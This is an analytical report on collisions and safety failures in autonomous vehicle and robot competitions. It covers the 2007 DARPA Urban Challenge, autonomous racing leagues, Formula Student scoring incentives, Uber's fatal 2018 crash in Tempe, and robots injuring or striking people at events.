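
| Time into the race | Robots | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 00 min | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet met the other two head-on while overtaking a queue | DARPA paused Skynet and XAV-250 |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben moved into the lane where Knight Rider had stopped | DARPA paused Ben |
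| 2 h 00 min | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Talos braked and DARPA paused both |
| 3 h 00 min | Caroline, Talos | The robots met in an open area | Collision |
| 4 h 00 min | Odin, Talos | Both set off from a junction | Talos braked and swerved |
| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | Talos cut in front of Skynet | Collision |
| 5 h 20 min | Talos, Ben | Talos turned left across Ben's path | Ben stopped |

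MIT's Talos appears in five of the seven. This may be due as much to how the list was compiled as to the car, since MIT's own logs were one of the main sources.

The encounters with Odin and with Ben began the same way. Talos waited at a junction for the other robot to pass. Its software decided when to go by estimating the time to contact, which is the distance to an approaching vehicle divided by its speed. When the other robot stopped at the junction, its speed fell to zero and the time to contact became infinite, so Talos set off. The other robot did too. Human drivers often settle who goes first with a glance, but Talos's software used only current movement and could not estimate what a stationary car would do next.

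### How Caroline and Talos touched

In their first encounter, Talos detected Caroline as a moving object, predicted that it would turn across the road, and braked. An hour later they met again in an open area without lanes. Caroline was stopped near the exit Talos was heading for, then drove slowly towards Talos.

This time Talos's software classified Caroline as a fixed obstacle. It planned a path through the gap between Caroline and a fence, and kept adjusting the path as the gap narrowed. Just before contact it found no safe path and made an emergency stop, but both vehicles were still moving when they hit. Caroline retired from the race soon afterwards.

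### How Skynet and Talos collided

Cornell's Skynet and MIT's Talos were both trying to join a one-way road called Main Circuit. The logs from the two cars give this sequence:

1. **Skynet hesitated.** Its software drew the lane boundaries by joining GPS points with straight lines, which cut off part of the lane in a sharp turn. Concrete barriers took up much of the rest. Small changes in the measured shape of the barriers made the turn look impossible for a moment, and Skynet tapped its brakes.
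2. **A phantom obstacle appeared.** The software grouped some sensor readings wrongly and placed an object in the lane where there was none. Skynet braked hard. The phantom lasted about two seconds, long enough for the planner to treat the lane as blocked.
3. **Skynet reversed** towards the stop line to try the turn again.
4. **Talos passed the chase vehicle.** Talos should have queued behind the DARPA car that was following Skynet. A bug in its map had made the lane 3 metres too wide on the left, so it drove past and up to the stop line.
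5. **Skynet dropped its lane limits.** It moved forward again, now ignoring small obstacles. When the turn still looked impossible, the planner removed the lane boundaries as well. It found no path even then. The software did not allow a second reverse, in case the car went back and forth forever, so Skynet waited.
6. **Talos pulled out.** Nothing was coming from the left, and its software treated Skynet as a fixed object to drive around.
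7. **Skynet moved off.** As Talos came past, another small change in the readings made Skynet's path look clear, and it drove forward at about 1.5 m/s.
8. **Talos turned right**, close in front of Skynet, to line up with its lane on Main Circuit. It ran out of safe paths 0.55 seconds before contact.

DARPA sent Talos a pause command 0.4 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent it. Talos was still moving at 1.5 m/s when the cars touched and took another 0.75 seconds to stop.

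Talos's emergency plan also made things worse, because it combined the hardest permitted braking with the steering from the last workable path, which curved right, towards Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that in an emergency the planner should prioritize avoiding a collision over staying in the lane. Main Circuit was one-way, so Talos could have run wide without meeting oncoming traffic.

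Skynet did not react. Its software had stopped using the lane boundary to limit Skynet's own path but still used it to select which vehicles to consider, and Talos was outside the boundary. The sensors on Skynet's sides gave only weak position data and no speeds, so the software began tracking Talos as a moving object only one second before the crash, when Talos came into view of the front sensors. By then, Skynet had barriers on its right and Talos on its left.

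### Why a slow car was harder to detect

Talos's software ignored apparent movement below 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), which made a collision possible when Skynet set off more slowly than that. Talos would have passed safely if Skynet had stayed still. If Skynet had set off faster, the software would have marked the space ahead of Skynet as off-limits, and Talos would have given way.

MIT chose the threshold because a lower one would have made Talos brake for more cars that did not exist. As a car moves, its sensors detect objects from new angles, and a fixed object can seem to move when a different part of it comes into view. In one example, Talos's lidar picked up a small patch of wall through a gap. As Talos drove on, the visible patch shifted along the wall, and the software reported a moving car.

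Cornell's software had the opposite weakness. It estimated which readings belonged to which object, and a wrong guess could make it detect an obstacle that wasn't there, as happened in the turn. A team can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and these two cars were set at different ends of that trade-off.

Recognising Skynet as a car would have helped MIT's software, because a stopped car may start again. The software had tried to identify vehicles until June 2007. During a demonstration for DARPA that month, it briefly lost track of a car at a junction and then counted that car as a new arrival, so MIT's vehicle went ahead of it out of turn. The team then switched to classifying objects only as fixed or moving.

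Other teams marked any object they had seen moving, so it still counted as a vehicle after it stopped. When the researchers later ran a camera-based vehicle detector on Talos's recordings, it found Skynet in only some of the images and also reported vehicles among the trees. Even a perfect detector would not have shown when Skynet would move.

### Recovery modes

Both teams had programmed their cars to relax normal constraints after a period without progress. *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* (Leonard, How and colleagues) explains that each robot had six hours to cover 60 miles. A recovery mode was sensible under that time limit, because a car that waited forever behind an obstacle that wasn't there could not finish. DARPA's rules also called for a "traffic-jam" mode for long delays at junctions.

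After ten seconds behind a stationary vehicle, Talos could stop keeping to the centre of its lane and, if the rules allowed and the way was clear, overtake on the other side of the road. Skynet's recovery went further and took several minutes to run its full course:

- It checked that the blockage was not a brief sensor error.
- It reversed or looked for another route.
- It cleared its record of obstacles, in case an old mistake was blocking the way.
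- It widened the permitted lane, then ignored obstacles, starting with the smallest.

Skynet's recovery mode ran ten times in the six hours. It probably helped the car finish, and most of the episodes did not end in a crash. But Skynet applied fewer limits the longer it failed to interpret a situation, and a timer cannot show whether a car is stuck because its software has detected an obstacle that isn't there or because something real is in the way.

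The recovery mode was only part of the cause in this collision. It made Skynet reverse and then wait in the middle of a junction, where Talos's software treated it as a fixed object. Talos was not in a recovery mode when it passed the chase vehicle. The map bug had given Talos the extra room. Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors, and recovery modes are not among them. Two are that the cars kept too rigidly to their lanes.

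That is consistent with a narrower criticism of recovery modes. Leaving the lane can be the right way to get past an obstacle or avoid a crash, as long as the software then monitors the whole area the car may enter. Skynet's software allowed it to leave the lane without monitoring a wider area for other vehicles.

Both cars were still able to finish the race, with Talos in fourth place. At racing speeds, misjudging another car costs much more.

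### A rival that braked early

In April 2024, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) car crashed into an opponent while trying to overtake it in a two-car contest at the first Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League event. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that the software predicted the opponent would head for the inside of the corner and planned to follow it through the next two turns. The opponent braked earlier than predicted.

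The software predicted a single path for each rival, based on the fastest line around the track. If a rival was 40% of the way from that line to the edge of the track, the software predicted it would stay at 40%. It scaled the rival's speed in a similar way. This method suits a competent opponent that is driving normally, since all the teams want a fast lap, but it works less well against a car that brakes early out of caution or because of a fault.

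Small timing errors matter a lot in braking zones. If one car slows from 60 to 30 m/s and the car behind does the same half a second later, the gap shrinks by 15 metres.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that predicting one path per rival is not enough. Predicting several would help with uncertainty but would not fully solve the problem, because the rival also responds to what the TUM car does. They suggest methods from game theory, which would consider both cars' choices together.

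The TUM team also found a weakness in its testing. In simulation, its car had raced only against copies of its own software, so every opponent drove in a broadly similar way even when the team varied the settings. The team proposes a shared simulator in which different teams' software could race. Before the four-car final, the team simulated many more overtaking situations, and the car went on to win with a clean pass.

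### The 2025 final in Abu Dhabi

Six cars started the league's next final, on 15 November 2025. The car from Unimore, the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, took the lead from TUM on the second of 20 laps. On lap 12 it came up to lap Constructor University's car, which was in last place, and hit it at Turn 1. Both cars retired, according to The Race's *Everything we learned from A2RL's 2025 Abu Dhabi return*.

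The published accounts agree that Constructor's car was unusually slow, but not on what it did next:

- Marko Bertogna, head of the Unimore team, told The Race that "a very slow car" had crossed into a new direction while another car was overtaking his.
- TUM MIRMI's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi* describes the car as driving very slowly and not reacting.
- Autosport's *A2RL Season 2 Finals show a lot can happen*, a sponsored article, has it faltering in the corner and coming to a halt.
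- Constructor University's *High-speed learning* describes a collision in mid-turn but does not explain why its car was slow.

Wilde (2025), in *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing*, quotes Bertogna as saying that even a human driver could not have avoided the crash. TUM's car, close behind, got past on the inside, but it had a different line and more time, so its escape doesn't show whether the crash was avoidable. To find out, someone would have to compare the Unimore and Constructor logs, as MIT and Cornell did with theirs.

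Events earlier in the race help explain why Unimore had so little room. Lambertini and colleagues, from the Unimore team, report that on lap 6 their car lost about 2.3 seconds while lapping a slower one, and the car behind closed to less than 15 metres. Under the league's rules, a car with a rival that close must leave at least 3.5 metres free at the edge of the track on the side where the rival may overtake.

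Giving way took the Unimore car off its normal line, and its front tyres slid more than usual. The software that sets the car's pace treated this as a loss of grip and made the car accelerate and brake more gently in that part of the track. The slower pace kept the rival within 15 metres there, so the Unimore car had to give way again on each of the next four laps. The team now wants its planner to report such manoeuvres so that the pace software can ignore them.

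If the rule still applied at Turn 1, Unimore's car had to leave space for TUM on one side while the Constructor car was moving across on the other. This fits Bertogna's account and TUM's pass on the inside, but it isn't stated directly in any of the accounts. A right-of-way rule written for two cars can leave the middle car of three with no room on either side.

### When the car ahead stops

A driverless car often stops when it has a fault. In a race, the stopped car becomes an obstacle on the line that every other car's software is designed to follow.

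At Imola on 5 September 2026, Unimore was leading when a technical fault stopped its car abruptly. EVs & Beyond's *Five cars, no drivers* reports that the PoliMOVE car was following within a second and hit it from behind.

Whether the follower can avoid hitting the leader depends on the gap, how quickly the follower reacts and how hard each car brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 m/s, one second (50 metres) apart. If they brake equally hard, the follower avoids contact as long as its brakes act within that second. If the leader brakes at 20 m/s² and the follower at only 15 m/s², the follower needs 21 metres more to stop, which leaves it 0.58 seconds to react. If the cars are half a second apart, it has 0.08 seconds.

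*TUM autonomous motorsport* (Betz et al., 2022) gives realistic figures for the delay. The software in its Indy car took an average of 0.31 seconds to turn a lidar reading into a command, and the actuators added 0.06 seconds. That car could have stopped in time from a one-second gap but not from a half-second gap. Cars usually set up a pass by following closely, so a car racing to win will often be too close to stop in time.

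Cautious software can also bring a race to a standstill. Amaritei and colleagues note that at the 2024 event in Abu Dhabi, some cars stopped when they came close to another car, and the cars behind them queued because they could not overtake.

Unimore's own car stopped in that year's race for a different reason. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes how its motion sensors dropped out for 0.4 seconds as it entered Turn 5, which threw off its position estimate. The software detected the problem, rejected the estimate and brought the car to a safe stop. When the team later replayed the fault in simulation, they found that without the stop, the car would have stayed close to its true path until the uncertainty in its position passed the safety limit, a variance of 0.03 m² (a typical error of about 17 centimetres). If the positioning system had recovered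 before then, the car could have kept racing.

The team uses such replays to weigh the risk of a crash against the risk of losing a race because a car stopped unnecessarily. That calculation should include the risk to the cars behind. A higher threshold for stopping leaves fewer stopped cars on the track, but it also lets a car with a poor position estimate keep racing next to others.

### Bad data on the Indy ovals

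The documented crashes and spins in the Indy Autonomous Challenge each involved one car, and bad data or faulty software contributed to most of them.

The TUM car spun 360 degrees during testing at Indianapolis in 2021, after entering a corner at 61 m/s. *TUM autonomous motorsport* traces the spin to two problems that coincided. A new turbocharger setting made the engine's power surge and fade. Then the GPS position stopped updating for several cycles. When updates resumed, the car's position estimate jumped sideways, and the controller steered sharply to correct an error that had built up unnoticed. Engine power was fading at that moment, which made the car less stable, and the rear slid out. The car stopped just short of the track boundary. PoliMOVE's car had a similar spin, and the teams and organisers agreed to change the turbocharger, wings and suspension of every car.

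**Las Vegas, January 2022.** The TII EuroRacing car's software wrongly detected a rival ahead, a "ghost car". According to *er.autopilot 1.0*, the software corrected the steering and cut the throttle, then braked. This response caused the car to spin and touch the track boundary.

**Indianapolis, later testing.** Frozen software triggered the emergency stop that crashed Indiana University's car as it left a turn.

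The rules probably did much to prevent collisions between the cars. In the passing matches that Saba and colleagues describe, race control gave the defending car a fixed speed, starting at values such as 125 mph, and the attacker had two laps to pass. A pass counted only once the attacker was at least 30 metres ahead. Because the defender's speed was known and it was confined to a lane, the attacker had much less to predict than a car in Abu Dhabi, where rivals choose their own braking points.

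Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the four-car race at Las Vegas in January 2025 also had no incidents, despite several overtakes. That is encouraging, but it was a single race on an oval, where cars brake far less than on a road course.

Bad data doesn't always lead to a crash or even a stop. On lap 10 of the 2025 Abu Dhabi final, a motion sensor on Unimore's car gave false readings for about half a second, which disrupted its speed estimates. The software lowered the car's performance targets for that part of the track, and the car kept racing. This incident and the 2019 crash at Modena, when TUM's car lost braking force just before a corner, show that the outcome depends heavily on where and when the software changes a limit.

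### Could the vehicles tell each other their plans?

After the Urban Challenge, DARPA reported that its traffic drivers had found it unnerving that they couldn't make eye contact with the robots. The drivers started watching the front wheels for a hint of where the robots would go.

Fletcher and colleagues propose that autonomous vehicles should send each other their intentions by radio. Each vehicle would begin with very cautious assumptions about the others and relax them only for those that had shared their plans. They also acknowledge that some vehicles will not have the equipment, that others may send inaccurate data, and that in military use an opponent may not cooperate and could block the signals.

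Contest organisers can solve the first problem by fitting the same radio to every car. Inaccurate data are harder to fix. When Caltech's van Alice crashed in 2005, its position estimate was wrong by about 9.5 metres, and a message based on that estimate would have put the van in the wrong place on every other vehicle's map. Position messages from other vehicles should therefore add to what a car's own sensors detect, never override it.

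Sharing plans probably would not have prevented the Skynet collision either. Skynet's planner switched from "blocked" to "clear" just as Talos was pulling out, so a plan shared a few seconds earlier would have shown Skynet waiting. A simpler message with Skynet's position and speed might have helped more. It would have identified Skynet as a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s, which was too slow for Talos's software to detect as movement. Talos could also have sent its position to Skynet, whose side sensors were weak, but this would have helped only if Skynet's software had stopped ignoring vehicles outside its lane.

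In racing, teams also have competing interests. A leading car that announces its braking point helps the car behind time an overtaking attempt, and a team could gain by sending a misleading plan. Even a plan sent in good faith may be out of date as soon as the rival responds to it.

Teams have much less reason to hide that their car is stopping. If a car broadcast a warning as soon as it detected a serious fault, the cars behind could start braking before their own sensors had confirmed that it was slowing. At 70 m/s, roughly the top speed at Imola, each tenth of a second saved would give them 7 more metres to stop in. The fault might also disable the radio, so the other cars would need to treat silence as a possible warning, which would mean slowing down whenever reception is poor.

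## How do scoring and deadlines change the risks that teams take?

Organisers can discourage dangerous driving with three kinds of rule. An admission test keeps a machine off the course until its team shows that the machine can do certain things. A penalty takes away time or points but lets the result stand, while disqualification cancels the result.

Only the admission test takes effect before a machine can endanger anyone. Officials impose penalties and disqualifications after a dangerous move, so these rules reduce risk only if teams expect them and program their machines accordingly.

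### How DARPA chose its finalists in 2007

McBride and colleagues, from the XAV-250 team, list the stages teams had to pass to reach the Urban Challenge final: a video, a technical paper, a site visit where DARPA assessed the vehicle, and a qualifying event. Eleven teams reached the final.

The qualifying event had three test areas:

- **Area A** tested driving in traffic. About a dozen cars circled an oval roughly 300 metres round, in both directions. The robot had to turn left through gaps between them and pull out from a stop sign onto a narrow road beside a concrete barrier.
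- **Area B** was a network of streets with many stalled cars and some parking manoeuvres. It was the most like the final.
- **Area C** tested who goes first at junctions, and whether the robot could find another route when the road was blocked.

The XAV-250 truck completed more than a dozen laps in each of its two attempts at Area A, though it once hit or climbed a curb. It did not finish either attempt at Area B. On the first, it jumped a curb, and a memory chip then came loose and crashed the program that processed data from its main lidar. The truck kept rolling at idle speed, with no lidar-detected obstacles on its map, until DARPA paused it just short of a plastic banner. The second attempt ended when the truck did not pause when DARPA commanded it to.

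DARPA admitted the truck to the final anyway, so it apparently did not require a pass in every area. DARPA could still use the disable command, and a chase vehicle followed each robot.

### Building a machine to pass the test

An admission test shows only how a machine performs on the day of the test, and teams can prepare for that day at the expense of preparing for the contest. McBride and colleagues learned from other teams that a significant number had designed specifically for the site visit. These teams often used a substitute vehicle, sensors or software, knowing they would run something different at the qualifying event.

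The XAV-250 also changed a great deal after its visit. The team had marked the lanes of its test course with reflective tape, which made the lidar detect obstacles that were not there. For the demonstration, the team temporarily raised the lidar software's minimum obstacle height from 25 centimetres to 1 metre. The truck passed, but during those runs the lidar check would have missed a low wall or a small child, although the radars might still have detected them.

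After the visit, the team concluded that it could not finish its own software in time. With DARPA's agreement, the team replaced most of that software with MIT's and rebuilt much of the computer system to match. The system that raced was therefore very different from the one DARPA had assessed.

The visit was still useful because it exposed the time-out that released the truck's brakes. But organisers who want to rely on an early test need to repeat it after major changes.

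### Inspection in Formula Student

Formula Student starts its checks months before the event. Teams submit documents describing the car, and a driverless team also sends an unedited video of the car driving itself. The video must show, in split screen, what the software detects and the path it plans, and must end with an emergency stop. Teams lose 10 points for each late submission, and a team that is more than a day late normally loses its place.

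At the event, a car must pass every part of the technical inspection before it may drive itself. The emergency brake test comes last. If the car is later damaged and needs repairs, it must pass inspection again, so teams have a reason to avoid a crash even when it would lose them few points.

The rules let teams change their software calibration after inspection. Teams need to do this to adapt to the track, but it also means a team can pass with cautious settings and then race with riskier ones. Officials learn much more from inspection about whether the car can stop than about how it will drive.

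Teams had limited time at Formula Student Germany 2026, a six-day event with 84 places, up to 42 of them in the Driverless Cup. The order of inspection depended on the results of a registration quiz in January, so teams that did badly in the quiz were inspected later and may have had less time to fix faults.

### What penalties cost

Fletcher and colleagues explain that DARPA's 2007 final was a race against the clock, so its time penalties let teams compare danger and delay in minutes. Suppose a risky turn brings a ten-minute penalty one time in five. The turn then adds two minutes on average, so a team that cares only about its time should take it rather than wait three minutes for the traffic to clear.

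Formula Student sets different penalties for different driverless events. Acceleration is a 75-metre sprint, and trackdrive is ten laps of a course marked with cones:

| Offence | Acceleration | Trackdrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knocking over a cone | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| All four wheels off the course | Disqualification | 10 seconds |
| Unsafe stop after the finish | Disqualification | 50 points |

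An unsafe stop includes stopping outside the marked area or facing the wrong way. A car that stops unsafely loses 50 of the 200 points available in trackdrive. The penalty for contact between cars ranges from two minutes to disqualification, but this matters mainly in the endurance event, where several cars with human drivers share the track.

A team may gain by accepting a small penalty. If a tighter line saves 0.3 seconds a lap, it saves 3 seconds over ten laps, which is more than the penalty for hitting one cone. But officials do not replace fallen cones during a driverless run, and a car that loses its way because a cone is missing does not get another attempt.

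The points formula also affects how fast a team should drive. In trackdrive, a team earns 5 points for each completed lap, plus up to 150 points for its time:

time points = 150 × (2 × fastest time / team's time − 1)

Suppose the fastest car takes 200 seconds. A team could finish in 300 seconds with cautious settings and score 100 points, or in 240 seconds with bold settings and score 150. If the car with bold settings crashes after five laps, it scores 25. The bold settings give a higher average score if the crash risk is below 40%. If laps earned no points, that limit would be 50%, so rewarding completed laps makes caution somewhat more attractive.

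In driverless autocross, teams get two runs, and the score is based on the first time or the average of both, whichever is lower. A bad second run therefore cannot reduce a team's score. This encourages a safe first run, but it also means the team risks little in the second run other than damage to the car.

### When a risky pass pays

The same reasoning applies to overtaking, where a mistake also endangers a rival. Suppose a team has a chance p of winning if its car stays behind, and a chance q if the car passes cleanly. The risk of contact is r, and contact means disqualification. The pass improves the team's chance of winning if:

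(1 − r)q > p, or r < 1 − p/q

If contact means disqualification, a team whose chance of winning would rise from 25% to 30% with a successful pass improves its odds by attempting it only when the risk of contact is below about 17%. For a trailing team whose chance would rise from 2% to 10%, the threshold is 80%. Disqualification does little to deter the trailing team because it takes away only a 2% chance of winning.

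This calculation assumes that the team cares only about winning, estimates the risk correctly, and always loses its result after contact. It leaves out repair costs, reputation and the value of finishing in a lower place. The table adds two of these, measured against the value of a win:

| What the team stands to lose | Highest risk worth taking, 25% to 30% | Highest risk worth taking, 2% to 10% |
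|---|---|---|
| Only the chance of winning | 17% | 80% |
| Also a finish without winning, worth a fifth of a win | 9% | 23% |
| The chance of winning, plus a repair bill worth half a win | 6% | 13% |

Scoring and deadlines affect the trailing team most, so an organiser can reduce desperate attempts to overtake by awarding prize money for lower places or by making teams pay for the damage they cause. Awarding a prize only to the winner increases such attempts.

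A time penalty can be a much weaker deterrent than disqualification. If the first team would still have a 20% chance of winning after contact and a penalty, attempting the pass improves its chance of winning as long as the risk of contact is below 50%. If the trailing team would still have its original 2% chance, the attempt improves its chance unless contact is certain.

Teams differ in how much a poor performance could damage their reputation. McBride and colleagues, who worked mainly for large companies, argue that companies have to consider liability and bad publicity, while a university has little to lose. This is a company team's view of its rivals, but it suggests that the same penalty can deter some teams more than others.

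None of these figures includes harm to the other car or people nearby. The risks also add up over a race. If ten passes each carry a 10% risk of contact and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one contact is 65%. Each pass could make sense to the team attempting it even if the race would be more dangerous than the organisers would accept.

### Rules that punish waiting

Contests also need rules against delay, because a stopped machine blocks the course and may lead others to make risky manoeuvres, as when Skynet overtook a queue in 2007. But these rules also increase the penalty for caution.

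The XAV-250 left the final because of such a rule. The problem first appeared in Area C of the qualifying event, where a barrier blocked the road just before a checkpoint the truck had to reach. The planning software found no legal route, so the truck tried to go around the barrier through a yard, between construction barrels and a tree. On another attempt, it made a U-turn across a lawn.

The software normally stopped treating curbs as limits after about 90 seconds without progress, a recovery mode like those of Talos and Skynet. The team raised the timer to about 15 minutes to keep the truck off the grass while they worked on a fix, then forgot to change it back.

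In the final, the truck stopped at a junction where its software mistook either the curve of the road surface or a rain gutter for a curb. With the original timer setting, it would probably have moved on after 90 seconds, but it kept waiting, and DARPA disqualified it for excessive delay. When the team reached the truck, the planner already had a valid path and was waiting for the timer to run out. McBride and colleagues call the decision fair.

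The team had made the truck more cautious, and DARPA removed it for waiting. The curb it detected was not real, so waiting made nobody safer. The case is better evidence that forgetting a temporary setting is dangerous than that a rule forced a team to take risks. Another team could still conclude that it should keep its timers short, which would make its robot drive over real curbs sooner.

Formula Student's limits leave more room for caution because they remove cars that are barely working without forcing slow ones to speed up. A driverless car that stops has 30 seconds to start moving again. In trackdrive, it must average at least 2.5 m/s over the first three laps and 3.5 m/s on each lap after that, about jogging speed.

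The organisers may also grant another run if someone used the remote stop to keep the track safe, or if the radio signal failed through no fault of the team. As with the free repeats at Indianapolis, the team loses less by stopping, so the member holding the stop button has less reason to hesitate, although a repeat is not guaranteed.

### Too little time to test

A fixed race date can make teams take risks before the scoring starts. The XAV-250 team agreed in mid-August 2007 to use MIT's software for a race whose final was on 3 November. The team had limited success with the software until early October, when MIT members came to help tune it. The two teams then had about a week of joint testing in California, which wildfires cut short, before the qualifying event.

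The team had driven at more than half a dozen places, but always with a side road between a blockage and the next checkpoint, so it had not found the flaw that appeared in Area C. It then struggled to test a fix because the practice areas at the event had no similar layout.

The morning of the final shows more directly how a deadline can create danger. One of the truck's computers would not start, and the team had to remove the whole rack to replace its power supply. While preparing for the start, the team found that a faulty connector was causing the steering and brake controller to send bad data. Only two vehicles were ahead in the queue, and the navigation unit needed about 20 minutes to settle after a restart, so the team fixed the connector without restarting the whole system.

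Some corrupt data remained, and when the truck launched, the controller turned the steering fully left. DARPA let the team line up again, and after a complete restart the truck set off normally. McBride and colleagues call the earlier decision not to restart a clear mistake.

Organisers could have removed the reason for that decision by letting a team that reports a fault move to the back of the queue without losing time. The team would then have time for a 20-minute restart. Organisers could also require a full restart and a steering check after any repair.

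### What the robots' failure rates measure

McBride and colleagues estimated how often the robots in DARPA's finals failed. They assumed that failures occur at random, independently of each other and at a constant rate α per mile. The chance P of covering x miles without a failure is then:

P = e^(−αx), so α = −ln(P)/x

They took the share of finalists that finished as P:

| Final | Finished | Distance | Failures per mile |
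|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5 of 23 | 132 miles | 0.012 |
| 2007 | 6 of 11 | 60 miles | 0.010 |

Both results are close to one failure per 100 miles, the team's rough estimate for its own 2005 truck in testing. From that estimate, a team member had calculated that the truck had a 27% chance of finishing the 2005 race.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the numbers are so small. One more finisher in 2007 would have made the rate 0.0075, and one fewer would have made it 0.013. The calculation also treats all the robots as equally reliable. The team warns against reading much into the figures and notes that people helped some of the finishers.

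Failing to finish is also a poor measure of harm. The XAV-250 counts as a failure because it waited too long at a junction, which hurt nobody. Talos and Skynet collided, but both count as successes because they finished. The number of finishers depends on how quickly officials disqualify a stationary robot.

The team compared its estimate with US road statistics, which showed one injury per 1.1 million miles, and concluded that people were about 10,000 times better at preventing minor accidents. But this compares robots that did not finish with people who were hurt. Collisions would be a closer measure of danger. The robots in the 2007 final collided with each other twice in somewhere between 360 and 660 miles of driving, since six of them covered 60 miles each and the rest covered less. That is roughly one collision per 180 to 330 miles, at low speed and without injuries, though two collisions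 are too few for a reliable rate.

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

Companies testing driverless cars on public roads also compete, though without a finish line or a points table. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber, the ride-hailing company, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, had one human operator on board to supervise it.

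The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
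| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator began to steer |

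Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

Several design choices disabled, delayed or limited braking:

- **Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off** whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could confuse each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.
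- **Uber's system waited for one second** after recognising an emergency, to check the hazard or let the operator take over. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the second began.
- **The system did not brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash.** If it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, relying on the operator to do more.

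The one-second wait probably mattered less than the other choices. If the car had braked at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at about 18 mph instead of 39. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

Volvo's emergency braking would probably have done much better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the car avoided her in 17. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo was assessing its own product.

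Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false braking, but a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause one. Racing teams loosen their monitors for a similar reason, but Uber removed an independent safeguard and relied on a person instead.

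The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' Cruise still used two.

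The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, weak oversight by Arizona, and the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk. It attributed Uber's failures to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB did not list competition as a cause, and the reasons given for the braking decisions were technical. Uber may have felt pressure to keep up with its rivals, but showing that this pressure led to the decisions would take evidence of how Uber made them. Cruise used two operators, which suggests that competition did not force a company to use only one.

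After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety functions available while its own system was driving, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision, and put a second operator back in each car. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for testing automated vehicles on public roads. Uber did not have to pass a test comparable to the emergency stop that a Formula Student car must demonstrate before driving itself on a course marked with cones. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for preventing crashes and managing inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit.

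## What happens when robots compete close to people?

Robot arms and humanoids often compete within reach of players, staff and their own teams. They usually move more slowly than racing cars, but there may be no barrier between them and people, and even a slow machine can trap a hand.

### The chess robot in Moscow

In July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at the Moscow Chess Open. The arm was playing three opponents at once, according to FOX 9's *Russian chess robot breaks child's finger during Moscow match* (2022). In a video described by The Washington Times (2022), the arm removed a piece from the board, and the boy quickly moved another piece onto the same square. The arm reached for the new piece and gripped his finger instead. It took about 15 seconds to free him.

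BBC's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during Moscow Open* reports that four adults came to help the boy and that he finished the tournament in a cast. He returned the next day, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022).

The robot was probably autonomous, since the reports describe it as playing the games itself, although people were responsible for running it. The stated causes come from Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, who said that the operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws", that players had to give the robot time to respond, and that the boy had hurried (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*). According to Tech Newsday's *Chess Robot Breaks Seven-year-old Boy’s Finger In Russia* (2022), he also distanced the federation from the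 robot, which it had rented.

An emergency stop might not have released the boy. A gripper that stops moving can keep holding whatever is in it, so a machine that can trap someone also needs a quick way to open.

### Humanoids on the track

Beijing held the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025. During a track event, a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree ran straight into a staff member (O'Connor, 2025, *Highlights & Laughs from the 1st World Humanoid Robot Games*). It is unclear whether the person was hurt.

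A person was probably steering the robot. Unitree's founder said the company had used a remote controller for its H1 robot in the 1,500 metres, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'*. *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (Yu, 2025) explains that the Unitree robots in the 100-metre final were also remotely controlled, while their Tien Kung Ultra rivals steered themselves using cameras. Asia Business Daily's *Charging Ahead Despite a Person in Front* criticised the Unitree robot for being unable to stop for someone ahead and compared it to a remote-controlled drone with legs. A remote operator offers little protection if they react late and the robot cannot detect obstacles itself.

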